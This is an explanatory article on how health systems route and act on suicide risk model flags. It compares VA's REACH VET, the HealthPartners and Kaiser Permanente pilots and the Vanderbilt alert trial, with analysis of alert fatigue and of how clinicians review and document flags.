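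Clinicians have reasons to treat repeat flags lightly. Officials at all seven facilities told GAO that they already knew most of the flagged veterans, who were in VA care. VA's unpublished evaluations suggested that the model may mainly pick out people who already get the most intensive mental health care.

But a clinician may know a patient without knowing that the patient is at risk. VA clinicians can place a separate high-risk mark on a veteran's record, based on suicidal thoughts or behaviour. GAO found that 74,888 of the veterans the model flagged, or 76%, had no such mark beforehand, and only 5,438 of them, about 7%, received one later. Providers may have looked into the rest and found no immediate danger, or they may not have looked very hard. GAO's counts don't show which.

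### Other ways to assign the decision

HealthPartners, which provides care and health insurance mainly in Minnesota and western Wisconsin, made case managers responsible for contacting flagged patients in a pilot described in *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare* (Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues, 2022). The case managers already supported insurance plan members who used a lot of outpatient care, had frequent psychiatric hospital stays, or had a serious mental illness or substance use disorder. Each week they received a list of the members on their registry who were in the top 2.5% for risk. They were to call everyone on the list and conduct a C-SSRS interview. None of them had conducted this interview before the pilot.

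HealthPartners changed this design twice after hearing from the case managers. At first the list included people who were eligible for case management but had never joined. Supporting them was one reason for choosing outreach, but the case managers had trouble reaching them by phone. HealthPartners then restricted the list to members active in case management within the past two years. The share of completed interviews went up, but the people who were hardest to reach no longer got a call.

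HealthPartners' second change was to let case managers decide whether to repeat the interview with members who had recently completed one. The list came out weekly, so the same members kept reappearing, sometimes while still in hospital. The change formally covered only the interview, but one case manager took it as permission to skip pointless calls and said it "kind of took the pressure off". Like VA, HealthPartners had begun with a strong expectation of contact and relaxed it for patients whom staff had already assessed.

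Kaiser Permanente Washington's pilot avoided unsolicited calls by flagging only patients who were already due for a visit. The flag appeared beside the patient's name in the clinician's schedule, and the clinician was supposed to conduct the C-SSRS during the visit. Nobody had to decide whether to contact the patient, but the clinician still had to decide whether to ask about suicide. Patients without an appointment could not be flagged, so this design couldn't reach people who had stopped coming.

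It also allowed flags to go unseen, because clinicians had to switch on the display by hand and some of those Yarborough and colleagues interviewed had never done so. Their patients' flags had no effect on care, even though the clinicians had not decided to ignore them.

VA has proposed another arrangement for its note-searching tool, which looks for patients who have both an active opioid use disorder and access to a firearm. The tool is one of three projects besides REACH VET in VA's 2024 AI inventory that focus on finding veterans at high risk of suicide (Government Executive, 2025). According to Nextgov, VA had considered asking every patient about firearms but decided that the question might make patients worry about why staff kept asking. The tool uses only what patients have already voluntarily told a clinician.

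After an alert, a mental health clinician reads the matching notes and can talk with the veteran about having a friend or relative keep the firearm, though the veteran can refuse. The notes let the clinician check the alert itself, since they show at once if the software has mistaken a relative's gun for the veteran's. A REACH VET provider can't check a flag this way, because no single line in the record can show that a statistical score is wrong.

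The table below draws on GAO and VA's guides for REACH VET, Yarborough and colleagues for HealthPartners and Kaiser, and Nextgov for the firearm-access tool. REACH VET has two rows because its rules differ for new and repeat flags.

| Programme | Who sees the flag first | Who may decline contact | Is a reason recorded? | Time allowed | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REACH VET, first flag | Facility coordinator | The provider, if outreach is clinically inappropriate | The note has an entry for this, but a reason may not be required | One week for the coordinator, then one for the provider | Managers can see the missing step on the dashboard |
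| REACH VET, repeat flag | Facility coordinator | The provider | No note needed unless care changes | No separate deadline specified | It looks the same as a decision not to call |
| HealthPartners | Case manager | Nobody at first; later the case manager, in practice, for recently assessed members | No requirement described | None specified, but a new list comes out each week | The member reappears on the next list if still in the top 2.5% |
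| Kaiser Permanente Washington | The clinician with the next appointment | Not applicable, but the clinician can leave out the interview | No requirement described | Until the end of the visit | The visit goes ahead without the interview |
| VA firearm-access tool (proposed) | Mental health clinician | That clinician | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

### What clinicians and managers said

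Between May and November 2020, Yarborough and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians and 10 administrators from the two pilots and from Kaiser Permanente Northwest, which was considering a model but had not adopted one. Nearly everyone involved in the pilots took part, so the findings aren't limited to the views of enthusiasts or critics. Because the interviews record what staff thought, they can't show whether patients were better off.

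Sixty per cent of the staff had a favourable first impression of the model, about a quarter had mixed feelings, and four people thought it was unhelpful or added little. Nearly three quarters felt that health systems had a responsibility to monitor suicide risk with the data they hold. The worries were mostly about what a particular clinician would have to do when the model flagged a patient.

Workload was one concern. Other algorithms were already assigning patients to the HealthPartners case managers, and one manager recalled wondering "how many different algorithms are we running right now?" In Washington, clinicians had to fit the interview into a visit of fixed length, along with whatever the patient had come to discuss. When the answers were worrying, they also had to find further care and document everything. Some of the less experienced HealthPartners case managers thought the work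 belonged in mental health or primary care. Across the three systems, staff broadly agreed that experienced mental health clinicians should handle the flags.

Clinicians also worried that a flag exposed them to blame in a way that a note in the record did not, because someone could later ask what they had done about the flag. "If I'm the only one accessing it that's a major liability," one Washington clinician said, adding that sharing the flag with a care team would reduce that liability. A clinician in the Northwest imagined being off sick for a few days while a flag went unanswered and the patient died by suicide. Whether or not a court would hold the clinician responsible, fear of blame could lead clinicians to make calls that protect them more than they help the patient, or to avoid looking at flags at all.

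If a team is responsible for flags, each member may assume that another has called the patient. VA avoids this confusion by naming one provider for each veteran, but the provider may still worry about blame and needs a deputy when on leave.

Some of the frustration was about patients for whom staff had nothing more to offer. A past suicide attempt stays in the record, so a patient can remain at high statistical risk for years while already receiving every service the health system has. Case managers said they kept getting flags for such patients. Some also thought the model was flagging patients because of medication changes or new providers that were signs of progress for them. Clinicians wanted clear instructions for these cases and for patients who didn't answer the phone. All but one of the HealthPartners interviewees named unreachable patients as the biggest barrier, and one estimated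 reaching about half the people on the list.

The staff worried less about patients' reactions once they started making calls. One HealthPartners case manager had expected direct questions about suicide to make members uncomfortable, but found that most were fine with them. Another had received no complaints.

### Mandatory or discretionary contact

Contact by default mainly protects patients from neglect. A provider who is busy, or who feels sure that a patient is fine, still has to make the call. The call can also help a patient who isn't suicidal. According to VA's 2018 overview, flagged veterans spend 66 times as many days in mental health beds as VA patients in general, so flagged patients who aren't suicidal often have serious needs.

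Review before outreach lets the clinician use information the model lacks, such as a patient's request that the clinic stop calling. But its value depends on how well reviewers choose whom to contact.

Suppose reviewers decline to contact a share *d* of all flagged patients, and a share *m* of the patients who will go on to attempt suicide or die by it. If outreach works equally well for everyone who would otherwise have such an event, then:

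contacts per event prevented, with discretion = contacts per event prevented, without discretion × (1 − d) / (1 − m)

If reviewers choose no better than chance, *m* equals *d* and the two averages are the same. Staff then make fewer calls and prevent proportionally fewer events. Discretion makes the average call more useful only if reviewers are less likely to turn down patients who are truly at risk than other flagged patients. Even then, the total number of events prevented falls if reviewers turn down any patients who are truly at risk.

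GAO's counts come to about 13 newly flagged veterans a month at an average facility, or roughly 160 a year. If their risk matches the 5.2% that Harris and colleagues found for flagged veterans generally, about eight a year will attempt suicide or die by it within 30 days of being flagged. If we again assume that outreach prevents a tenth of these events, calling every newly flagged veteran would prevent about 0.8 events a year, or one for about every 190 calls.

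If providers could decline half the calls and were fairly good at choosing which, they might turn down only two of the eight. The average would improve to about 130 calls per event prevented. The facility would make 80 fewer calls a year, saving 40 hours at half an hour each, but it would prevent 0.6 events instead of 0.8, so one more veteran would attempt or die by suicide every five years. Providers have to review the record in either case, so discretion saves only the time on the phone. For a first flag on a list this short, that seems a bad trade, and VA's rule looks right.

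Calling all of the roughly 2,230 patients in the top 5% of risk at an average facility would take around 1,100 hours, or about seven people working full time for a month. A health system with a list that long has to let staff choose whom to call, or make the default contact something that takes less staff time, such as a letter.

The calculation also leaves out any harm from the calls. If repeated calls wear patients out, as the HealthPartners case managers feared, mandatory contact is easier to justify for a first flag than for a tenth. VA and HealthPartners both ended up close to this position.

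Requiring providers to contact flagged patients doesn't guarantee that they will. In March 2017, a month after REACH VET's national rollout, providers had attempted outreach for only 43% of flagged veterans, although the requirement was already in place. The share rose as VA sent monthly figures to regional leaders, gave extra help to facilities that were behind and introduced the note templates. VA did these things together, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

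Measuring a step can also distort it. VA's dashboard counts contact attempts, so a voicemail left at an old number might count. At HealthPartners, the interview completion rate improved partly because the list no longer included the people hardest to reach.

The main problem with discretionary contact is that a considered decision not to call can look the same as a notification nobody opened. VA has this problem with repeat flags because a provider who decides against further steps doesn't have to write anything down. A better default would be for the provider to call unless they record a reason not to by a deadline. An average facility has about 34 repeat flags a month, so if each reason took a minute to enter, the whole facility would spend about half an hour a month on them. Clinicians could still reasonably object. One in Washington complained that the growing documentation requirements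 seemed to serve "someone besides me and the patient", and people can soon start ticking a mandatory box without thinking.

VA officials have suggested a different way to reduce unnecessary calls. They told GAO that outreach might do more good if it focused on flagged veterans who also show signs of dropping out of care, and VA drew up a proposal to test this. Such a rule would direct calls to veterans whom no clinician is currently seeing and spare those in weekly treatment. It would also shift part of the decision from the provider to whoever writes the rule. The rule would not select Ruth, because she keeps her appointments, so her provider would still have to open her record to learn about her sister.

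## Showing the flag to a clinician during a visit

A clinician who gets a flag during a visit has only until the patient leaves to act on it, whereas a REACH VET provider has a week. The patient has also usually come about something else. Clinicians can't agree or disagree with a flag they haven't noticed, so how it appears on the screen partly determines how much control they have.

An interruptive alert is hard to miss, but it takes time from every clinician who gets one, including those whose patients are in no danger. A passive icon at the edge of the screen is easy to ignore.

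### The Vanderbilt trial

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in a randomised trial at three Vanderbilt neurology clinics. Some neurological conditions, such as Huntington's disease, raise the risk of suicide, but not all of these clinics screened every patient for suicide risk. Neurologists helped design the alert and asked for an easier way to document an assessment, so the team built a C-SSRS form into the record system.

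When a patient's score at check-in reached Vanderbilt's 2% threshold, the record system randomly assigned the visit to an alert or an icon. The alert appeared in a window the next time a clinician opened the patient's chart. *Clinical Decision Support to Prevent Suicide*, trials.co's copy of the trial's registration, lists five responses. The clinician could complete the C-SSRS, agree to assess the patient another way, disagree and give a reason, report that someone had already done the screening, or dismiss the window, which left an icon on the screen.

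In the other group, the clinician saw only the icon, labelled "elevated suicide risk score". Hovering over it opened the same window, so the groups differed only in whether the window opened by itself. The ethics board let the researchers enrol patients without asking for consent, because a request to join a trial about suicide risk could have prompted the conversation the researchers wanted to measure.

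Over six months from August 2022, the model flagged 596 (8%) of the clinics' 7,732 encounters. The flagged encounters involved 561 patients, with an average age of 59, and 71 clinicians, most of them senior neurologists or doctors in training.

| | Interruptive alert | Icon | Same clinics a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters above the threshold | 289 | 307 | 832 |
| Clinician chose to assess risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) | Not applicable |
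| Documented assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) | 64 (8%) |

The alert made the rate of decisions to assess about 11 times as high. The paper describes this effect as an 18-fold increase, but that figure is an odds ratio. The difference is far too large to be due to chance.

Clinicians could also type comments into the window. They left 40, including 27 in the alert group. In 32 comments, clinicians noted whether the screening had taken place or that its result was negative. In four, they called the alert inappropriate for the patient, and in two, they said they had put off the screening. Four complaints in 596 encounters is very few, but commenting was optional, and clinicians who found the alert pointless could close it without commenting.

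### Clicking and documenting

Two members of the research team read the notes from every encounter in the trial. Of the 121 encounters in the alert group where the clinician had chosen to assess the patient, they found a documented assessment in only 63. The lack of a documented assessment in the other 58 could have several explanations.

Some clinicians may have asked about suicide and not written it down. Others may have meant to ask but run out of time, since the alert appeared when they opened the chart, possibly before they had spoken to the patient. Some may have clicked just to dismiss the alert, because agreeing to assess the patient another way closed it immediately. The trial counted that click as a decision to assess. The share of patients in the alert group whom clinicians actually assessed is therefore probably between 22% and 42%. The lower figure matters more for later care,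 because the next clinician can't learn from an assessment that isn't in the record.

In the icon group, clinicians documented 11 of the 12 assessments they chose to do. A clinician who seeks out an icon has probably already decided to act on it, though 12 cases are too few to conclude much from.

The 22% is also the fairer figure to compare with the previous year, when clinicians documented an assessment for 8% of patients with similar predicted risk. The difference is about one extra documented assessment for every seven times an alert interrupted a clinician. But this comparison wasn't randomised. By the time of the trial, the clinicians had been invited to seminars and sent a training video, and they knew researchers were studying their responses. They also had the new form, so part of the increase may be better note-keeping.

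The icon group's 4% was only half the previous year's rate, and it's hard to see why an icon would make neurologists ask about suicide less often. Most likely, the assessments were counted differently. The trial's documented assessments all seem to have followed a recorded decision to assess, whereas the researchers found the earlier ones by searching notes for phrases such as "denied SI" (suicidal ideation). If so, an assessment made without touching the icon would be missing from the 4% but would have been counted the year before, and the comparison with the previous year understates the alert's effect. Clinicians could also get an alert for one patient and an icon for the next, so they may have come to treat the alert as their cue to ask.

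### What the trial leaves open

The trial shows that an alert works better than an icon at getting clinicians to assess patients. But every group got a prompt, so the only evidence on how an alert compares with ordinary care is the previous year's rate of 8%.

The study also can't show whether assessments prevented suicide attempts. The researchers found no record of suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts, psychiatric admissions or mental health emergency visits in either group in the 30 days after the encounters. The absence of attempts isn't surprising, since 596 flagged encounters would lead to only two or three at the 0.45% rate from Vanderbilt's 2021 test.

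The absence of suicidal thoughts is harder to explain. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center, one in 23 patients flagged in earlier testing later reported them. At that rate, about 24 of the trial's 561 patients would have done so. The flagged neurology patients may have been at much lower risk than the hospital patients in the earlier test, in which case even more of the alerts were false positives than that test would suggest. Or patients may have had suicidal thoughts that Vanderbilt never recorded, and then the follow-up could not have detected a benefit.

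The researchers needed only 75 patients per group for their main question because they expected a large difference in how often clinicians chose to assess. Suicide attempts are so rare that testing whether the alert prevents them would require a much larger trial. If 0.45% of flagged patients attempt suicide within 30 days and the alert prevents a tenth of those attempts, a trial would need roughly 330,000 flagged encounters per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The registration included plans for a second phase of 18 months in other clinics outside mental health if the first phase met its goals, but it lists the trial as completed with the 596 neurology encounters.

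### Flags in Kaiser Permanente Washington's mental health visits

Neurologists seldom ask about suicide, so almost any prompt at Vanderbilt could have led to more suicide risk assessment. Kaiser Permanente Washington, by contrast, tested its flag in a mental health clinic where reporting frequent thoughts of self-harm on the PHQ-9 already prompted a C-SSRS interview.

The flag could therefore help only with patients who had reported few or no suicidal thoughts, or who hadn't filled in the questionnaire. Richards and colleagues counted the interviews completed at the 161 flagged encounters.

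| Patient's answer to item 9 | Flagged encounters | Completed C-SSRS interviews |
|---|---|---|
| More than half the days, or nearly every day | 57 | 54 (95%) |
| Several days, or not at all | 75 | 10 (13%) |
| No answer | 29 | 1 (3%) |

The flag was the only prompt for an interview at 104 encounters, and clinicians did 11 interviews, fewer than one a week. The study had no comparison group, so some of the 11 might have happened anyway. The middle row includes 25 patients who had answered "not at all", a group that a questionnaire can't pick out. Richards and colleagues concluded that the flag was simple and inexpensive to set up but "not effective".

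These clinicians did the interview almost every time a patient reported frequent thoughts of self-harm, so they were clearly willing to do it. One explanation for the difference is that the questionnaire triggered a prompt in the record, while the flag was a mark in the schedule that some clinicians had never switched on.

The other explanation is that clinicians trusted a patient's own words more than a score they couldn't examine. The clinicians Yarborough and colleagues interviewed couldn't see the predictors behind a flag. One was puzzled that patients with many past hospital stays or suicide attempts had no flag. Training had consisted of talks at team meetings and a summary card, and some didn't remember any training.

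The Vanderbilt trial helps separate these explanations. Both groups had the same kind of score, so the alert alone accounts for the increase from 4% to 42%. But even with the alert, only 22% of encounters had a documented assessment, compared with 95% in Washington when patients themselves reported frequent thoughts. The comparison is rough because neurologists and mental health clinicians differ in many ways, but it suggests that a more prominent flag would solve only part of Washington's problem.

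The evidence for questionnaires is also better. Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Suicide attempts decreased after adding suicide care to primary care* (2024) describes a trial in which clinics added risk screening and safety planning to routine primary care. The rate of suicide attempts in the 90 days after a visit fell by 25%. No study of flags during visits has shown a comparable effect, so a health system that doesn't yet screen its patients should probably start with screening. The reason to add a flag is that some patients at risk skip the questionnaire or deny having suicidal thoughts.

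Two newer studies test that case. Kaiser Permanente Washington launched a primary care pilot in October 2025, according to a copy of its registration on Syfrah (2025). The flag prompts staff to ask item 9, patients then complete a short C-SSRS themselves, and a designated team member does the safety planning. The researchers will compare how often at-risk patients get a safety plan before and after the launch.

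*Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) describes the other study, a trial in mental health clinics at Kaiser Permanente Northwest, HealthPartners and Henry Ford Health. When the model flags a patient who has skipped the PHQ-9 or denied suicidal thoughts on it, the clinician is expected to go on to the C-SSRS, as if the patient had reported suicidal thoughts. Clinics start using the flag in random order, each after a period of ordinary care, which provides the comparison that Vanderbilt's study lacked. The main outcome is the rate of suicide attempts.

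### Alert fatigue

The main argument against using alerts for every flag, even if they work much better than icons, is alert fatigue. Clinicians who see too many alerts, most of them irrelevant, pay less attention to them and get into the habit of closing the window, even when the alert matters. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites studies in which clinicians overrode more than 90% of medication alerts.

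Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, cite a large health system whose inpatient staff got 53,106 interruptive alerts a month. Together these took about 71 hours of staff time, or roughly five seconds each, which is hardly long enough to consider whether a patient might be suicidal.

Khan and Schnipper also interviewed 22 people who receive, design or oversee alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Very few of the clinicians they emailed agreed to take part, so those who did may have had unusually strong views. One person on the information systems side considered an alert very good if clinicians accepted it even 20% of the time. Vanderbilt's 42% looks excellent by that standard, but its alert was new, and the average clinician saw it only about four times in six months (289 alerts across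 71 clinicians).

A primary care doctor who sees 20 patients a day would get about eight alerts a week if the model flagged the same 8% of visits. If 0.45% of those alerts were for patients who attempted suicide in the next 30 days, as in Vanderbilt's earlier test, the doctor would see only about one such alert every six months. Nobody has shown that clinicians would still respond to 42% of alerts after a year under these conditions.

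The suicide alert also competes for clinicians' attention with every other alert in the system. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study of British hospital nurses that found those who got more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who got fewer than 10. A hospital could therefore improve the response to a suicide alert by removing other alerts. Khan and Schnipper's interviewees said this seldom happens, because committees worry more about missing a danger than about alerting too often, and staff have little time to review old alerts.

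### Choices that limit fatigue

The most direct way to reduce the number of alerts is to raise the threshold, but this misses more patients. Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which uses a model at patients' first mental health appointments, weighed the expected workload and read the records of patients whom a proposed threshold would newly flag (Hsin, Papini and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting and Preventing Suicide at Entry to Mental Health Care*). A health system can also count the alerts in a silent test, as Vanderbilt did. Vanderbilt's team set benchmarks for deciding whether to go ahead, according to the trial leader's slides (Walsh, 2025, *From Publication to Pragmatic Trial*). To avoid repeats, the trial left out patients who had completed a C-SSRS elsewhere at Vanderbilt in the past week.

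An alert that appears when the clinician opens the chart leaves time to ask about suicide, but it may interrupt a neurologist reading about a patient's tremor. Some of the Brigham clinicians wanted to set an alert aside and return to it later, and one preferred to get alerts in the afternoon, while writing notes. An afternoon alert might suit a prescription reminder, but an outpatient at risk of suicide may have gone home by then. A sensible compromise would be to let the clinician postpone the alert once and have it return before the visit ends.

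Asking clinicians why they closed a suicide alert makes it possible to tell a considered refusal from a reflex. A clinician may know that a colleague assessed the patient yesterday, and *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against treating every override as a sign of fatigue or unsafe care. Clinicians could give a reason when they closed Vanderbilt's alert, but they could also just dismiss it. If a reason were required, the health system would learn which alerts clinicians find useless and why. But every false positive would take longer to handle, and the evidence that such requirements are workable comes from single-site studies. Letting clinicians click a reason from a short list would limit the extra time.

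An alert can also contain the screening questions. *Finding the Right Level of Interruption to Improve Suicide Screening Compliance* (2025) describes an emergency department that selected patients for suicide screening using a list of 57 reasons for a visit, not a risk model. The share of these patients who were screened rose from 65% to 78% after the department introduced a passive prompt, then to 92% after it introduced an interruptive alert containing the C-SSRS. Other changes over the same period may have contributed. Still, with the questions already on the screen, clinicians have less opportunity to promise an assessment and then forget it.

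The last choice is who gets the alert. At Vanderbilt it went to whoever next opened the chart, and three of the 71 clinicians were genetic counsellors. In Northern California it goes first to a manager, also a clinician, who alerts the colleague due to see the patient. If the patient doesn't turn up, that colleague phones them. A message from a manager is harder to ignore than an on-screen window, but the arrangement depends on the manager passing on every flag. The model there scored 56,124 first appointments in just over five months, but Hsin and colleagues leave its effect on care to future research.

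## Reviewing the record before contact

A nurse working through a list of flags has time to read each patient's record, while a neurologist with a patient in the room does not. Reading the record can reveal that a flag is mistaken, and it can change who calls the patient and how soon.

### From the flag to a decision

The reviewer starts by checking that the data behind the flag are right. In Ruth's invented score, the suicide attempt eight months ago adds 1.5 to the total. If that entry were a mistake, such as an accidental injury coded as self-harm, her estimated risk would fall from 5.2% to 1.2%. The reviewer would also need to correct the record, or the same flag would come back. Clinicians raised concerns about poor data in the record in six of ten focus groups at Massachusetts General Hospital, according to *Implementing Machine Learning Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Clinical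 Practice* (Bentley, Zuromski and colleagues, 2022).

Correct data can still be out of date. Under VA's schedule, a provider may open the record two weeks after the list appears, and by then the patient may have been hospitalized, moved away or died.

Next, the reviewer reads the recent notes for changes since the patient's last assessment, such as a bereavement, a missed appointment or a worried call from a relative. This can be slow because the relevant facts are scattered. The clinicians Yarborough and colleagues interviewed said it took time to find past screening scores, earlier attempts and family history, and they wanted these in one place. They also said patients found it traumatic to keep explaining their history to new clinicians.

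A reviewer who finds a safety plan in the record also needs to read it, because its details may be out of date. A two-year-old plan, for example, may list a friend who has since moved away. The reviewer also needs to check whether the patient attended treatment, since a referral in the record doesn't mean that they went.

The reviewer also finds out who knows the patient. A short message to a therapist can answer a question that is still open after 15 minutes of reading the record, and the therapist may be the best person to call the patient. HealthPartners case managers found it harder to build rapport with members they had never met. According to the Department of Veterans Affairs' 2023 guide, the VA note template has separate statements for the outpatient and residential providers of a veteran in a residential programme, so a later reader can tell which provider did the review.

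The reviewer then decides whether someone should contact the patient and, if so, who should do it and how soon. If a note suggests immediate danger, the reviewer should follow the health system's emergency procedure instead of adding the patient to a call list.

The reviewer's main advantage over the model is access to facts that were never coded, such as why a patient missed an appointment or what the patient's daughter told the receptionist. The model uses much the same record, and its advantage is mostly in calculation. It weighs hundreds of entries over several years in the same way for every patient, which no reviewer can do in 15 minutes.

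### How well clinicians and models predict

*Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians' Assessments of Suicide Risk* (Nonacs, 2025) describes a test of clinicians' judgement at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Massachusetts. The study, led by Kate Bentley, Chris Kennedy and Taylor Burke, covered 89,957 patients and 2,577 clinicians. After a structured assessment that included questions about suicidal thoughts, plans, behaviour and intent, the clinician rated the patient's overall risk as minimal, low, moderate or high. The researchers then looked for emergency department visits coded as suicide attempts. They also built models from the 87 items clinicians had documented in these assessments.

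The table gives accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), which here means the same as the C-index. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Setting | Attempted suicide within 90 days | AUC of clinicians' ratings | AUC of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient | 0.12% | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Inpatient | 0.79% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Emergency department | 2.40% | 0.60 | 0.76 |

Clinicians did worst in the emergency department, where attempts were most common. One likely reason is that many patients assessed there are already in crisis, so they are harder to tell apart. The models used only what clinicians had written down, which suggests clinicians gathered useful information but lost some of it when they reduced it to a single rating.

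The gap may overstate the clinicians' weakness. A four-level rating produces many ties, and the AUC counts each tie as half right, which puts the rating at a disadvantage against a finely graded score. Patients rated high risk also probably received more care. If that care prevented some attempts, some correct ratings would look wrong.

However, these clinicians had assessed their patients directly. A reviewer deciding whether to call has only the record, and has to distinguish between patients who all scored high enough to be flagged. That is probably harder, so a reviewer's accuracy could well be lower than the table suggests. It seems safer to use the review mainly to decide how soon to call and who should call, and to remove a patient from the list only for a specific reason.

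In *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning* (2022), Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues tested whether patients' answers and a model identify different people. They studied 120,398 visits at Vanderbilt at which staff, usually nurses, had asked the short C-SSRS questions while Vanderbilt's model ran in the background. For attempts within 30 days, the model alone had an AUC of 0.73 and the C-SSRS answers alone had 0.82. Combining them raised the AUC to 0.87–0.89. The combination with the highest AUC used the C-SSRS result for anyone who reported suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and the model's score for everyone else.

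The model added little at the top of the list. Among the 5% of visits ranked highest, about as many as had a positive screen, the combined models caught 70% to 76% of the attempts and the C-SSRS answers alone caught 73%. The gain came further down, among patients who had reported nothing. The next table estimates that gain for the top 10% of visits, using the paper's percentages and assuming that the list included everyone who screened positive.

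| Group | Visits | Attempts within 30 days | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive on the C-SSRS | 5,400 | 142 | 2.6% |
| Negative, but in the combined top 10% | 6,600 | About 19 | 0.3% |
| Everyone else | 108,300 | About 44 | 0.04% |

Patients in the middle row had a high statistical risk but denied suicidal thoughts. They were about seven times as likely to attempt suicide as the patients below them, but about a ninth as likely as those who screened positive. That supports contacting them, though less urgently. The estimate is based on about 19 attempts, and the researchers counted only attempts recorded at Vanderbilt. Positive screens also led to care that may have prevented some attempts, so the true gap between the top two rows could be larger.

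The two methods also work best over different periods. The AUC of the C-SSRS answers fell from 0.84 for attempts within a week to 0.77 for attempts within six months, while the model's AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.76. A flag is therefore a better guide to lasting risk than to immediate risk, and a reviewer should judge urgency mainly from recent notes and what the patient has said.

Neither study shows that clinicians make better decisions when they see a risk score, because in both a formula combined the information. A clinician might ignore the score, as many apparently did in the Washington pilot, or give it more weight than better evidence about the patient. A more accurate judgement also helps only if it leads to effective care. A trial that began in February 2025, according to a copy of its registration on Syfrah, is testing whether giving clinicians the score reduces suicide attempts. It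 randomly assigns whether each patient's clinician receives the score and follows a planned 4,000 emergency psychiatric patients for six months.

### When the flag and the clinician disagree

Statistical and clinical risk can each be high or low, which gives four combinations. The protocol by Stumbo and colleagues describes the same groups.

Ruth's score passed the threshold, and the note about her sister's death made the nurse more worried. She should get a call the same day, if possible from someone she knows. The call is urgent because of the bereavement, since a score of 5.2% over 90 days is no reason to call today rather than Friday. If a patient like Ruth already had a safety plan, the nurse would check whether it still made sense after the death.

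Marcus, 58, has a high statistical risk but no known signs of immediate danger. The model has flagged him for three months running because of a suicide attempt two years ago and several hospital stays. Yesterday his therapist asked him directly about suicide, judged that he was in no immediate danger and updated his safety plan. A call from a stranger would add little, so the reviewer tells the therapist about the flag instead, and she agrees to ask him again on Thursday.

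The decision would be different if the last mental health note about Marcus were five months old. His clinical risk would be unknown, which is easy to mistake for low, and he should get a call within the week. Clinicians can find it hard to accept risk they can't see. A leader at Kaiser Permanente Northwest told Yarborough and colleagues that clinicians resisted making safety plans for patients whose suicidal behaviour was long past and who were being seen for something else, though "those patients really are at risk."

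VA reviewers will often see a high risk score for a patient whom clinicians had not identified as high risk. According to slides from the Veterans Health Administration, VA's health care arm, clinicians had identified only 30% of veterans in the top 0.1% of predicted risk as high risk from signs and symptoms.

Dana, 29, is at high risk on clinical grounds, but her algorithm score is close to the minimum. She has seen a doctor only twice in five years, so the model had almost no data about her and the low score is not reassuring. Her brother phones the clinic to say that she has lost her job and keeps talking about not being around much longer. A clinician should call her that day. Staff need a way to add patients like her to the call list, and a low score should never be a reason to cancel a call.

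Tom, 45, comes in about his knee. The algorithm hasn't flagged him, he answers "not at all" to item 9, and his notes contain nothing worrying. He needs no outreach, just the usual questions at his next visit. But in the Vanderbilt estimate, about a fifth of all attempts followed visits by patients who neither screened positive nor ranked in the top 10% for predicted risk. An accurate entry in Tom's record would therefore be "no current sign of raised risk" rather than "not at risk."

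### A sound decision and its record

Outcomes are a poor test of any single decision. If 5% of flagged patients attempt suicide, a reviewer who rejected every flag without reading the record would seem to be right 95% of the time. A fairer test is whether the reviewer looked at the available information and had a specific reason for the decision.

Good reasons not to make a separate call include a thorough assessment in the past few days, a current hospital stay, an error that caused the flag, and the patient's request for letters instead of calls. "Seems stable" is too vague a reason. A denial of suicidal thoughts at the last visit isn't enough either, because one of the model's main purposes is to find patients who deny such thoughts.

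Nor does a reviewer have to think an attempt is likely before deciding to call. Brown, Benhamou and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Algorithms in Suicide Prevention*, surveyed 68 mental health clinicians, of whom 87% thought that missing a high-risk patient was worse than flagging someone who wasn't at risk. Just over half of that group chose the highest option offered, "5 times or more". If a miss is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, acting on a risk is worthwhile when:

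probability of an attempt > 1 / (1 + *k*)

With *k* at 5, the cut-off is about 17%, more than three times Ruth's score. A 5% threshold makes sense only if a miss is at least 19 times as bad as an unnecessary call. That ratio seems reasonable, because an unnecessary call is a small burden and a suicide attempt can be fatal. But a reviewer who took "five times" literally would call hardly anyone on the list.

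The record should let a colleague follow the decision without repeating the review. For Marcus, it might read:

> I reviewed the 3 April flag on 4 April. The record confirms an attempt two years ago. Dr Lee saw him yesterday, asked about suicide, found no immediate danger and updated his safety plan. I have told her about the flag and am not arranging a separate call. She will ask again on Thursday, and will phone him that day if he doesn't come.

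This gives the evidence and its date, names the person responsible and covers what happens if Marcus misses the appointment. "Flag reviewed, no action needed" would leave all of that out. For a patient who does need a call, the record should also name the caller and set a deadline.

If reviewers consistently record their decision and their rating of clinical risk for every flag, the health system can also check later how many of the patients they declined to contact went on to attempt suicide. That data would replace the guess about reviewers' accuracy in the earlier calculation of what is lost by giving reviewers discretion.

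### Explaining why the model flagged a patient

In the survey by Brown and colleagues, 94% of the clinicians wanted to know which features had led to a flag, and 88% said that knowing would influence their treatment. Almost all (94%) said they would change what they did if the features included an increase in suicidal thoughts, compared with 32% for a metabolic condition such as diabetes, 31% for a cardiovascular condition and 25% for middle age.

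The respondents were a small, self-selected group answering questions about an imagined system. Half specialised in suicide prevention, and none was a psychiatrist. Still, the pattern in their answers complicates the design of a flag. Clinicians would respond to increased suicidal thoughts without a model, and part of what a model adds is combinations of less obvious features. Brown and colleagues argue that the model loses its purpose if clinicians act only when the features look intuitive, but they also warn that clinicians may ignore an unexplained flag.

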